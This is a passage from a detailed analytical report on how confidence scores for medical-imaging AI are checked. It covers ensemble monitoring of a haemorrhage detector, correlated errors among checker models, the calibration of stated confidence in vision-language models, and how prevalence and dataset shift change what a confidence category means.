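The study doesn't test the guarantee either. Gamble and colleagues chose their thresholds to maximise performance on the test slices instead of deriving them from an error rate. They also seem to have ranked each score against all the calibration slices, not only those with the type of bleed in question. If so, the proof doesn't apply. On outside data from the RSNA collection, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, fell from 0.920 to 0.695.

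### Asking a vision-language model how sure it is

General-purpose vision-language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are also closed systems, but a user can get more from them than a label. The user can ask for a confidence between 0 and 100% along with the answer, or ask the same question several times. The answers can differ between runs because the model picks its words partly at random, and the share of runs that give the most common answer can serve as a measure of confidence.

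In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society. They ran each case 20 times and also tested a combined score, which multiplies each answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. For example, if a model chooses answer A 12 times with an average stated confidence of 80%, and answer B eight times with an average of 90%, counting alone gives a confidence of 60% in A. The combined score is 48% for A and 36% for B.

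The table shows how often each measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one, with 0.5 being a guess.

| Model | Accuracy of first answer | Stated confidence, first answer | Share of 20 runs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

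Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence was hardly better than guessing. Counting its repeated answers worked fairly well. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a single stated confidence did slightly better than counting answers across 20 runs. With only 94 cases, this small difference could be due to chance, as could the combined score's lead over plain counting. Still, the results suggest that a method that works for one model may not work for another.

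Counting repeated answers also requires a model whose answers vary on hard cases and agree on easy ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* measured how consistently newer models answered questions about breast tissue images, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.97 and Grok 4.2 reached −0.03. Most answers from a model that nearly always repeats itself get the same confidence of 100%, while the most common answer means little if the answers vary almost at random.

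Most tests find that models' stated confidence is too high. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), models rated their confidence in each suggested diagnosis from one to five. When Gemini 3 Flash gave the top rating, at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Agreement was higher when ratings were higher, so the ratings carried some information.

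Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested models on 856 chest X-rays and found an ECE of 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.411 for GPT-5.1. Their standard appears strict, since a single invented or missed finding makes the whole report count as wrong. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested older models on children's wrist X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, so its stated confidence is useless for choosing which ones to check.

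A more accurate model's stated confidence is not necessarily more reliable. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, asked six models simple questions about brain MRI slices, such as whether a tumour was visible and on which side. The most accurate, Gemma-4-12B, was right 67% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for the others. It was also the most overconfident when wrong, with an average stated confidence of 96.8%. Wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence made up 33% of all its answers, which is practically all of its mistakes.

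Gemma was only slightly more overconfident than MedGemma-4B, which averaged 94.9% confidence on its errors. Gemma also had the lowest overall share of confident errors, because it made fewer errors. All six models have published weights, so the study did not test closed products. But closed models also state their confidence in the text they generate, and Han and colleagues' result for Gemini 3 Pro points in a similar direction.

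A hospital can correct part of this overconfidence itself. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models. Neither larger models nor different prompts reliably fixed the overconfidence, and confidence estimated from repeated answers was also too high. The largest Qwen3-VL model had an average confidence of 95% over 20 runs but was right 65% of the time. Platt scaling, the two-number correction described earlier, worked much better than new prompts. On questions with a fixed choice of answers, it cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 in the mid-sized models.

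The correction left stated confidence as weak as before at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For the three mid-sized models, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one with a probability between 0.52 and 0.60 on these questions. Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the answer depended on the image, which improved the ranking by 5.3 percentage points on average.

### What access to the internals adds

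Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest support for the maker's side in *Separating Capability from Confidence*. They trained two small vision-language models by rewarding right answers. On SLAKE, a medical test set, this raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 44% to 64%. But its stated confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, falling from 0.579 to 0.535 on this measure, because the model now stated almost the maximum confidence for nearly every answer. This may be one reason accurate models can be so overconfident.

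The model's internal values still contained information about whether its answers were right. Xie and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict this from the values just before and after the model answered. The table shows how well each source of confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. VQA-RAD is a second set of medical questions, which the team didn't use for training.

| Test set and source of confidence | Qwen3-VL-2B | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
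|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, stated confidence | 0.535 | 0.506 |
| SLAKE, eight repeated answers | 0.831 | 0.740 |
| SLAKE, internal values | 0.952 | 0.947 |
| VQA-RAD, eight repeated answers | 0.765 | 0.739 |
| VQA-RAD, internal values | 0.728 | 0.756 |

On SLAKE, the internal values were far better than anything an outsider could get, and they needed one extra pass through the model instead of eight full answers. But the add-on networks had learned from labelled SLAKE questions, while counting repeated answers requires no labels. The advantage disappeared on VQA-RAD. A hospital whose patients differ from the maker's data is closer to the VQA-RAD case, so the maker's access may be less useful there than the SLAKE results suggest. It is also unclear whether the results hold for larger models or for products that detect a single finding.

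Someone with access to the weights can also retrain a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each training question ten times, then trained it to state the share it got right. They repeated this with a black image in place of the scan and with different wrong options, to teach the model to state lower confidence when evidence was missing. For MedGemma-4B, the average ECE over three test sets fell from 0.416 to 0.155, and the score for ranking right answers above wrong ones rose from 0.549 to 0.693. On the hardest set, where the model was right less than a quarter of the time, the ranking was still no better than guessing (0.514).

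### Who should test the score

People who prefer outside checks can reply that many products don't supply a score, so a hospital that wants one today has to produce its own. They can also say that a maker's score is unverified at the hospital that buys it. The evidence supports this concern. Siemens calibrated its system on scans from each group of hospitals, Gamble and colleagues' detector did much worse on outside data, and Tombach and colleagues say that other sites would have to re-evaluate the study's confidence threshold.

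But this is a reason to test a supplied score locally rather than do without one. An outside check needs local testing too, and EMM also needs thousands of labelled scans to train its networks. A hospital choosing between two similar products should probably buy the one that shows a score, then use its own labelled scans to check and recalibrate that score. With a label-only product, it has to rely on outside checks.

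American regulation does little to encourage makers to show a confidence score. The FDA's class for triage software, described earlier, doesn't require one. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief of May 2026, regulators are moving towards overseeing medical devices throughout their use, but there are still few guidelines on how real-time monitoring should communicate a model's confidence.

The brief, co-written by developers of EMM, recommends that policymakers consider making performance monitoring a condition of deployment. Vendors would have to enable monitoring before hospitals use a product, so that regulators wouldn't need to address each application afterwards. A vendor with several products would designate at least one core system to enforce safety and accountability standards across all of them. Since vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work, the brief suggests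 that an independent regulator or certifier may have to oversee the monitoring. For radiology, it proposes the American College of Radiology (ACR), which already accredits imaging facilities and is developing an accreditation process for AI. Real-time monitoring would become part of that process.

These duties don't require vendors to provide a tested confidence score with every answer. A vendor might satisfy a monitoring requirement with a monthly accuracy report, which wouldn't help a radiologist with the scan in front of her. An independent certifier could examine a product's internals confidentially and test its confidence score on scans the maker has never seen, although each hospital would still have to check the score on its own patients.

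The ACR's existing programme accredits the facilities that use AI, not the companies that make it, so its influence on vendors would be indirect. It could require hospitals to monitor confidence, which would give them a reason to prefer products that make this easy. Even without such a rule, hospitals can use purchase contracts to require the maker to supply the confidence score for every scan in a form they can export, and to tell them before an update changes it.

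## Whether the checks miss the same errors as the system

A check helps only if it can be right when the system is wrong. The earlier example with one extra model assumed that the two models' errors were unrelated. With five checkers, the same assumption makes their agreement with the system almost conclusive evidence that its answer is correct.

Suppose each checker misses 15% of bleeds and wrongly returns "haemorrhage" for 5% of scans without one. The product has returned "no haemorrhage". If it is right, all five checkers agree with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%. If it is wrong, they all agree only if all five miss the bleed, which happens with a probability of 0.15⁵, about 8 in 100,000. Bayes' formula then gives

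$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{all agree})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{all agree})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{0.95^5}{0.15^5}\approx\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times 10{,}000$$

On the Stanford test scans, the odds that a "no haemorrhage" answer was right were 2.9 to 1 before any checks. If five checkers made their errors independently, full agreement among them would leave about one wrong answer in 30,000. In EMM's actual counts, about one in eight was wrong when all five agreed.

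| | Missed haemorrhages | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the FDA-cleared product | 532 | 60 |
| Errors with which all five checkers agreed | 117 (22%) | 21 (35%) |
| Share expected from the invented, independent checkers | 0.008% | 0.00003% |
| Error rate each independent checker would need on these scans | 74% | 81% |

The error rates in the last row are calculated from the counts that Fang and colleagues published (0.74⁵ is about 0.22), and nobody measured them directly. The checkers' 74% miss rate applies only to bleeds that the product missed, not to all bleeds. Those scans are unusually hard, for the checkers as well as for the product.

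### Hard scans or similar models

Hard scans alone could produce this much overlap. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 bleeds are so faint that any model has a 75% chance of missing each one, while the other 820 are easy and a model misses 15 of them. Each model then misses 135 faint bleeds and 15 easy ones, for a total of 150, or 15%. If the errors of five checkers were otherwise unrelated, all five would miss the same 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the 135 faint bleeds that the product missed. That is about 32 bleeds, or 21% of everything the product missed, which is close to EMM's 22%.

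The other explanation is that the models have similar designs or learned from the same scans. Which explanation is right matters because a hospital can replace a checker that is too similar to the product, but it can't make a faint bleed easier to see.

Radiologists are a useful comparison because they share neither design nor weights with the software. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 3,902 head CTs from a Swedish emergency hospital. The first radiologist to read the scans missed 24 of the 176 confirmed bleeds.

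| | Share of all 176 bleeds missed | Expected misses among the radiologist's 24, if unrelated | Actual misses among the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous product B | 36% | about 9 | 21 |
| Aidoc's product | 10% | about 2 | 7 |

Järlevi and colleagues write that AI and radiologists often make non-overlapping errors. Aidoc's product found 17 of the 24 bleeds, which is a benefit, but both products missed two to three times as many as we would expect if the errors were unrelated. The true overlap may be larger still, because nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products considered negative, so any bleed they all missed isn't in the counts.

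The bleeds that the radiologists missed were mainly very small, shallow ones over the surface of the brain. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of another commercial product, reports that 10 of the 11 missed bleeds had a low severity grade. Stanford HAI reports that EMM's errors typically occur on scans that are also difficult for radiologists.

False positives depend more on the product. In the *Real-Life Performance* study, calcium deposits caused 16 of the 46 false positives, streaks from dense bone caused nine and tumours caused seven. In the Swedish comparison, one anonymous product made 85 of its 110 false findings on the falx, a membrane between the halves of the brain, or on the large veins nearby. These structures accounted for seven of product B's 98 false findings and seven of Aidoc's 39. A checker with a different pattern of errors could have exposed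 many of those 85 false findings.

Shared training data could add to the overlap. The vendor of the product that EMM monitored hasn't disclosed the product's training data, and there are few public collections of haemorrhage scans. *Deep learning for intracranial hemorrhage detection and classification in brain CT scans*, a systematic review, names two, RSNA and CQ500. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found substantial error correlations in simulations with real data, particularly between models that shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model.

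Fang and colleagues trained the open-source program and its checkers on different halves of the RSNA scans. They could have measured how much common training data contributes to shared errors by training both on the same half and counting the shared errors again, but they report no such comparison.

### How strongly errors correlate in medical imaging

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured this for models that outline a structure in an image, such as a polyp or a brain tumour. They took 11 public pretrained networks, left their weights unchanged and trained a small output layer on each. A model failed on an image if the quality of its outline fell in the bottom third of all results for that task. From the average correlation $\rho$ between the failures of $M$ models, they calculated an effective size:

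$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

Four models have an effective size of 4 if their failures are unrelated ($\rho=0$) and 1 if they always fail together ($\rho=1$). At $\rho=0.5$ the effective size is 1.6, and adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2.

Groups of four different networks had average effective sizes ranging from 1.56 for polyps to 2.92 for the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The effective size describes how much the failures vary together, so it can't be used directly as the exponent in the calculation above. Still, it shows how far the number of models can overstate the amount of independent evidence.

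Similar origins increased the overlap. Quality scores from output layers trained on the same network, or on two closely related ones, had average correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task, compared with 0.23 to 0.68 for the remaining pairs. In a larger set of 17 networks, members of the same family were also more alike than members of different families. The gap between related and unrelated networks remained after Choi and colleagues adjusted for how hard each image was, so image difficulty doesn't fully explain the overlap. This is a concern for EMM, whose five networks come from two families and all started from ImageNet weights.

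Training may also make different networks more alike. When the team retrained the full networks to outline the optic cup (the hollow in the optic disc), the correlation between different networks rose from 0.31 to about 0.6, and the effective size of a group of four fell from 2.4 to about 1.7. On polyps, the effective size hardly changed. In another test on the optic cup, five networks of one design, trained on overlapping parts of the same data, had an effective size of only 1.26.

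A poor outline is a milder failure than a missed bleed, so these figures can't be applied directly to EMM, but studies of diagnostic labels also find shared errors. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, every model tested misclassified the same 823 images of skin lesions, whereas chance would have produced between zero and three such images. *Toward AI-Assisted Sickle Cell Screening* found blood-smear images that several network designs got wrong and attributes this mainly to the images. The images may be the main cause, but networks trained on the same smears could also learn to make the same mistakes.

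General-purpose models share errors too. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on 32 real patient cases, and all seven failed the same 11. On average, two systems got the same pass or fail verdict on 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been unrelated. The benchmark consists of edge cases, so all seven would fail together less often in ordinary practice. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that many of the high-risk errors made by groups of three language models were unanimous.

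A more accurate checker may still miss the same errors as the system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. The paper used multiple-choice questions, where two wrong models can choose different answers. On a yes/no question about a scan, two wrong models must give the same answer, so a checker that is also wrong will always agree with the system's error.

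### Altered images and stable mistakes

Re-running the product on altered images is an even less independent check, because the same weights produce every answer. If the product mistakes a calcium deposit for blood, it will probably do so again when the image is tilted slightly, because the deposit is still bright. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.9 between the errors on different copies, the formula above shows that 18 copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

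A model's training can make these checks more likely to miss its errors. Developers commonly train models on altered scans, which teaches them to give the same answer despite the alteration, whether or not that answer is right. Le and colleagues trained their simulated products on scans with added noise and 90-degree rotations, then included noise and rotation among their test alterations. This may be one reason why using altered copies improved the simulated products' calibration but not their ability to distinguish patients with the condition from those without it.

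Altered images are better suited to catching mistakes that depend on noise or on a score near the cut-off. Kalita and Singh's results fit this, since stability was no better than guessing at finding errors among very confident answers. A separately trained network might disagree with a confident mistake. Using both checks could therefore catch more errors than either alone, but none of the studies described here ran them on the same scans.

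### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Fang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, training EMM on synthetic scans with faint bleeds, look-alikes and artefacts. This could help if the networks saw too few difficult examples, but not if a bleed leaves no usable trace in the image. Networks that learn to treat faint bright spots as blood may also raise more false alarms on calcium.

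A better test of more varied checkers gave mixed results. Choi and colleagues added four networks pretrained on medical images to their original 11. The average correlation between different networks fell slightly for polyps and the optic disc but rose slightly for the optic cup. They also picked the best network from each family and kept the top four. Across 1,400 random splits of the data from seven tasks, the effective size was below 2 in 65% of splits, including every split for polyps, hearts, brain tumours and skin lesions.

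A hospital would do better to choose checkers by counting shared failures on its own labelled scans, using only scans that none of the models trained on. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* compared networks' errors on everyday photographs, using a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from their accuracy alone and 1 is complete overlap. The average was 0.33 on new photographs and 0.19 on training photographs, so a test on training images could make the checkers look more independent than they are.

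Another vendor's product could serve as a checker. The Swedish comparison suggests this would help most with false positives. Järlevi and colleagues expect different designs to make different errors, but they don't report how many bleeds two products both missed, which a hospital would need to know.

The distance method by Gonzalez and colleagues, which uses a model retrained on radiologists' reports, flagged up to nearly half of the bleeds that a commercial product had missed. This is the only relevant test of a checker trained on reports, and nobody has compared the method with EMM on the same scans. Labels taken from reports also repeat the radiologists' misses. In the Swedish data, labels from the first radiologist's reports would have marked 24 of the 176 bleeds as normal, while labels from the second radiologist's would have marked eight. The products tended to miss the same bleeds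 as the first radiologist, so a hospital should train its checker on double-read reports if it has them.

### The errors that lost full agreement

EMM's defenders can accept that the checkers aren't independent and still recommend the method, because EMM doesn't use the independence calculation. Its thresholds come from the product's measured accuracy at each agreement level, which already includes the errors the checkers share with it. At least one checker disagreed with the product on 454 of its 592 errors (77%), and without EMM the radiologist would have had no warning about any of them.

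*Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case for agreement, which it calls a robust validation signal. When GPT-4 and Claude 3 gave the same diagnosis, it was right 91.3% of the time on one dataset and 77.6% on another. "Robust" seems too strong a word for the second dataset, where more than a fifth of the agreed diagnoses were wrong.

The 77% is a good reason to think that EMM's votes contain useful information. But an error without full agreement among the votes doesn't necessarily get a red, decreased-confidence signal. Fang and colleagues report how much accuracy would rise if radiologists corrected every error in the decreased-confidence category, which lets us estimate the share of errors it contains. At 15% prevalence, 93% of the product's negative answers are right and 7% are missed bleeds. The reported relative gain of 1.4% is 1.3 percentage points, so the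 category contains about 19% of the missed bleeds. The figures for 5% and 30% prevalence give nearly the same share. For false positives, the share is about 32%.

| Product's error | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 532 missed haemorrhages | 117 (22%) | about 315 (59%) | about 100 (19%) |
| 60 false positives | 21 (35%) | about 20 (33%) | about 19 (32%) |

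By this estimate, slightly more of the product's errors got a green signal than a red one, and most missed bleeds got yellow. The bleeds missed by both the product and the checks are mostly very faint. Radiologists are also most likely to overlook these, so a false green signal could do particular harm, although faint bleeds are arguably less urgent on average. A hospital could catch more of the other missed bleeds by treating every "no haemorrhage" answer without full agreement as doubtful. This would flag 415 of the 532 missed bleeds, but also 697 of the 1,544 correct negative answers.

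## Whether a confidence category states the right probability

A green signal from EMM means that the product's answer is more likely than usual to be right, and a red signal means that it is less likely. Neither signal gives a probability, so one radiologist might take green to mean 99% and another 80%, and nobody could say which of them is wrong. The lack of stated probabilities also makes it impossible to compute an expected calibration error (ECE), which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

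### Giving each category a number

A hospital can supply the missing numbers by counting, as described earlier, how often the answers in each category were right on scans with reliable diagnoses. It should count "haemorrhage" and "no haemorrhage" answers separately, calculate an uncertainty interval for each share of correct answers, and check the shares on later scans.

Suppose 180 of 200 green "haemorrhage" answers were right, and 12 of 20 red ones. The shares are 90% and 60%. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval with $z=1.96$:

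$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The green figure could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 93%, and the red one anywhere from 39% to 78%. The hospital would need far more red cases before showing radiologists the 60% figure.

The fourth step matters because stated and observed shares are identical by construction in the first set of scans, so the ECE there is zero and can't reveal a mistake. Suppose the next 100 "haemorrhage" answers include 80 green ones, of which 68 are right, and 20 red ones, of which 10 are right. The gaps between stated and observed shares are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. With so few scans, a result like this could easily be due to chance. Nobody has to choose bins for this calculation, because the categories serve as the bins.

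Fang and colleagues measured accuracy in each category but didn't turn it into stated probabilities, so EMM has no ECE. Their counts can be used to estimate the right probability for each category.

### One colour at three prevalences

The prevalence of bleeds in the Stanford test set was 45%, well above that of most hospital settings. To estimate the probability of a bleed for each category in another setting, one first needs the share of patients with a bleed who are placed in that category and the share of patients without a bleed who are.

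| Product's answer | Of 1,315 patients with a bleed | Of 1,604 patients without |
|---|---|---|
| "Haemorrhage", all | 783 (59.5%) | 60 (3.7%) |
| "Haemorrhage", full agreement | 632 (48.1%) | 21 (1.3%) |
| "No haemorrhage", all | 532 (40.5%) | 1,544 (96.3%) |
| "No haemorrhage", full agreement | 117 (8.9%) | 847 (52.8%) |

Among 10,000 patients at 5% prevalence, 500 have a bleed and 9,500 do not. The product answers "haemorrhage" with full agreement for 48.1% of the 500 (240 patients) and 1.3% of the 9,500 (about 124). That answer is therefore right for 240 of 364 patients, or 66%. This is Bayes' formula again, applied to one category instead of to all of the product's answers.

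The yellow and red rows below are rougher. They combine the earlier estimate of how many errors fall into each category with the false-alarm rates that Fang and colleagues report, which imply that about 39 correct "haemorrhage" answers and 24 correct "no haemorrhage" answers got red. (This reads the false-alarm rates as shares of all scans, which fits the way they change with prevalence.)

| Product's answer and category | 5% prevalence | 15% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
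|---|---|---|---|
| "Haemorrhage", all | 46% | 74% | 87% |
| Increased confidence (green) | 66% | 87% | 94% |
| Similar confidence (yellow) | about 26% | about 55% | about 75% |
| Decreased confidence (red) | about 12% | about 31% | about 52% |
| "No haemorrhage", all | 98% | 93% | 85% |
| Increased confidence (green) | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Similar confidence (yellow) | about 97% | about 91% | about 80% |
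| Decreased confidence (red) | about 79% | about 53% | about 32% |

At 5% prevalence, a green "haemorrhage" result is right about two-thirds of the time, and a red "no haemorrhage" result is right 79% of the time. The colours fit their definitions, because the green result is more accurate than the product's usual 46% for "haemorrhage" and the red result is less accurate than its usual 98% for "no haemorrhage". But a radiologist who reads the colours as levels of certainty would wrongly trust the green result more than the red one.

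"Similar" is also a poor name for the yellow category, at least for positive answers. At 5% prevalence, a yellow "haemorrhage" answer is right about 26% of the time, compared with 46% for all "haemorrhage" answers. The overall figure is much higher because a little over half of the product's positive answers at this prevalence are green.

The table also shows why a hospital should keep separate figures for the two answers. At 5% prevalence, 97% of all green answers are right. A screen that displayed "97%" next to every green signal would be well calibrated on average, but it would greatly overstate the probability that a green "haemorrhage" is right.

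Some of these figures are based on few scans. The 66% depends on 21 false positives, and chance variation in that count alone could put the figure anywhere from roughly 56% to 76%. The red row for "haemorrhage" is based on about 58 scans.

For all negative answers, Fang and colleagues report figures of 0.93 at 15% prevalence and 0.98 at 5%, which match the table. They produced the lower prevalences by resampling the same 2,919 scans, so the match confirms the arithmetic but does not test the assumption that the shares within each group of patients stay the same when the prevalence changes.

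There is also some doubt about which column applies to which ward. Fang and colleagues match prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5% to emergency patients, in-patients and out-patients, but their methods section describes an internal count of 8,935 scans with 34.8% for in-patients, 9.1% for out-patients and 6.5% for emergency units. If the count is right, emergency scans belong near the left-hand column. At 6.5% prevalence, a green "haemorrhage" would be right about 72% of the time, not 94%. A hospital should use its own prevalence for each ward rather than assume one from the type of ward.

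### When the hospital changes

A study of thyroid nodules directly tests the fixed-shares assumption. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on ultrasound images and sorted each image into one of three categories: biopsy recommended, no biopsy suggested, or review by a radiologist. Images went to review if the networks disagreed too much or their average probability of cancer was intermediate. Unlike a hospital product, these networks are open to their developers, but the categories raise the same problem as EMM's.

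The biopsy recommendation was right 95% of the time on 5,000 images from the original dataset, 71% of which showed a malignant nodule. The team then applied the same thresholds to 614 images from another dataset, 38% of which showed a malignant nodule.

| | Original dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant nodules recommended for biopsy | 80% | 58% |
| Benign nodules recommended for biopsy | 10% | 22% |
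| Biopsy recommendations that were right | 95% | 62% |

The first two rows are calculated from the published counts and percentages. If they had stayed the same, the lower share of malignant nodules would have reduced the last figure from 95% to about 83%. The remaining drop of about 20 points came from changes in how the networks handled the images. Sadib and colleagues publish their own table for prevalences from 5% to 70%, in which the same figure ranges from 29% to 95%. They are rightly cautious in calling it a sensitivity analysis, and the same caution applies to the EMM table above.

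The two thyroid datasets also differ in how the nodules were marked for cropping, so the shift between them may be larger than one between two similar hospitals. The "no biopsy" category shows why intervals matter. In the new dataset, it contained six images, all benign, so its accuracy was 100%, but the lower bound of the Wilson interval was 61%.

A hospital can sometimes notice this kind of failure before it has any labels. If the shares had stayed fixed, a biopsy recommendation for 36% of images would imply that about 37% of the nodules were malignant, and about 19% of images should have received "no biopsy". Only 1% did, and no prevalence can produce both figures, so the shares must have changed. A hospital could run the same check on EMM by comparing the number of scans in each colour with the number predicted from the product's overall rate of positive answers. A mismatch would mean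 that the old probabilities no longer apply, although a match wouldn't prove that they do.

Recalibrating a score on data from its original hospital doesn't solve the problem. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They then tested the networks on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system, and the area under the curve fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. To recalibrate the scores, they also fitted temperature scaling on CheXpert and applied it to the MIMIC-CXR images.

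| Network and finding | ECE before scaling | ECE after | Confidence in wrong answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.022 | 0.028 | 83% | 86% |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.181 | 0.181 | 72% | 76% |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.049 | 0.046 | 79% | 82% |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.100 | 0.105 | 70% | 74% |

The scaling hardly changed the ECE, and in all four settings it made the networks more confident in their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues present this as a systematic pattern, but only part of it is an empirical finding. All four fitted temperatures were below 1, and dividing by a number below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. The experiment does show that higher confidence was justified on the original data but not on the new data. The temperatures were fitted on 202 images, which would include only about seven cases of pneumothorax at the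 3.5% prevalence the paper gives for CheXpert, so they may not have been right for the original data either.

Calibration didn't get worse for every finding. Before any scaling, ResNet's ECE for effusion rose from 0.100 to 0.181 at the new hospital, while its ECE for pneumothorax fell from 0.080 to 0.022. A hospital that tests a multi-purpose product on one finding therefore can't assume that the result holds for the others. The low ECE for pneumothorax is also not very impressive, because a low ECE is easy to get for a rare condition. With a prevalence of 5.9%, stating 5.9% for every patient would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.056, close to DenseNet's 0.057.

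A larger study found some methods that work better under dataset shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and tested them on data from other scanners, populations or places. Averaging several models' predictions improved calibration both on data like the training data and on the shifted data. The best results under shift came from calibrating each model before averaging. Somebody building a set of checkers could do the same if the checkers reported probabilities instead of votes.

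For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data surprisingly improved calibration at new sites, probably by lowering confidence on unfamiliar images. A hospital would probably struggle to do this with a closed CT product, which presumably won't accept such pictures. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on data like the training data.

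That trade-off mainly affects makers that must serve hospitals they know nothing about. A single hospital needs calibration only for its own patients, so a few hundred local labels help it more than a method designed to work anywhere. It would have to repeat the labeling and calibration after a new scanner or a software update.

### Differences by sex, age and race

Patients within one hospital differ too. A Stanford HAI brief reports differences by gender, age and race but gives no figures, so a reader can't tell how serious the gaps are or which groups are worse off.

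A green signal could be less likely to be correct in one group because the group has fewer bleeds, or because the product and its checkers behave differently on the group's scans, which is the explanation preferred in the brief. Lowering prevalence from 30% to 5% reduces the probability that a green "haemorrhage" is correct from 94% to 66%, even if EMM performs identically in every group, so prevalence alone should produce some difference between age groups. A hospital can correct for this by using the group's own prevalence in the calculation above. Correcting for a difference in how the product and checkers behave requires labelled scans from the group, and perhaps retrained checkers.

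Measuring the differences between patient groups precisely would take more data than the Stanford test set provides. About half of its patients were male. If the 21 green false positives were split evenly between the sexes, each sex had about ten, and the accuracy of a green "haemorrhage" at 5% prevalence could be anywhere from about 52% to 81% for either sex. The range would be wider for smaller racial groups or for children. A test of this size could miss even a large gap, so hospitals would probably have to pool their cases to find one.

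### Finding the errors

Even if every category has the right probability, the categories might still be useless for deciding which scans the hospital should read twice. In an invented example, a product gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and two methods each sort all 100 into green and red.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Green answers | 50, of which 40 right | 75, of which 74 right |
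| Red answers | 50, of which 40 right | 25, of which 6 right |
| Stated probability, green and red | 80% and 80% | 70% and 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.31 |
| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Method A is perfectly calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Method B marks 19 of the 20 errors red, even though its probabilities are far off. The last row uses the earlier measure of how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that can decline to answer, calls this measure error AUROC and also treats it as separate from calibration.

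A hospital with labelled scans can correct Method B in an afternoon by replacing the stated probabilities of 70% and 60% with the measured 99% and 24%. It cannot correct Method A, because that method's categories contain no information. For such a hospital, the ability to rank errors is therefore harder to find than accurate probabilities and a better reason to choose a method.

In the thyroid study, which used real images, recalibration also cut the ECE, from 0.029 to 0.014, without improving the ranking of errors. Sadib and colleagues also found that disagreement among their five networks ranked errors less well than confidence in the averaged answer. EMM relies on the checkers' disagreement with the product rather than with each other, but the result is another reason to try the checkers' probabilities as well as their votes.

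A risk–coverage curve helps relate the ranking to practice. Coverage is the share of answers that the radiologist accepts without a second look, and risk is the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. These are the points for EMM on the Stanford scans, with the middle row estimated.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20% |
| Green and yellow | about 94% | about 17% |
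| Green only | 55% | 9% |

Accepting only green answers more than halves the error rate but means checking the other 45% of scans. Setting aside only the red answers lowers the error rate little, because most errors are in the yellow category. The three categories give an AUROC of about 0.73 for detecting errors, or about 0.68 with the scans reweighted to 5% prevalence. That is clearly better than chance but leaves many errors among the trusted answers.

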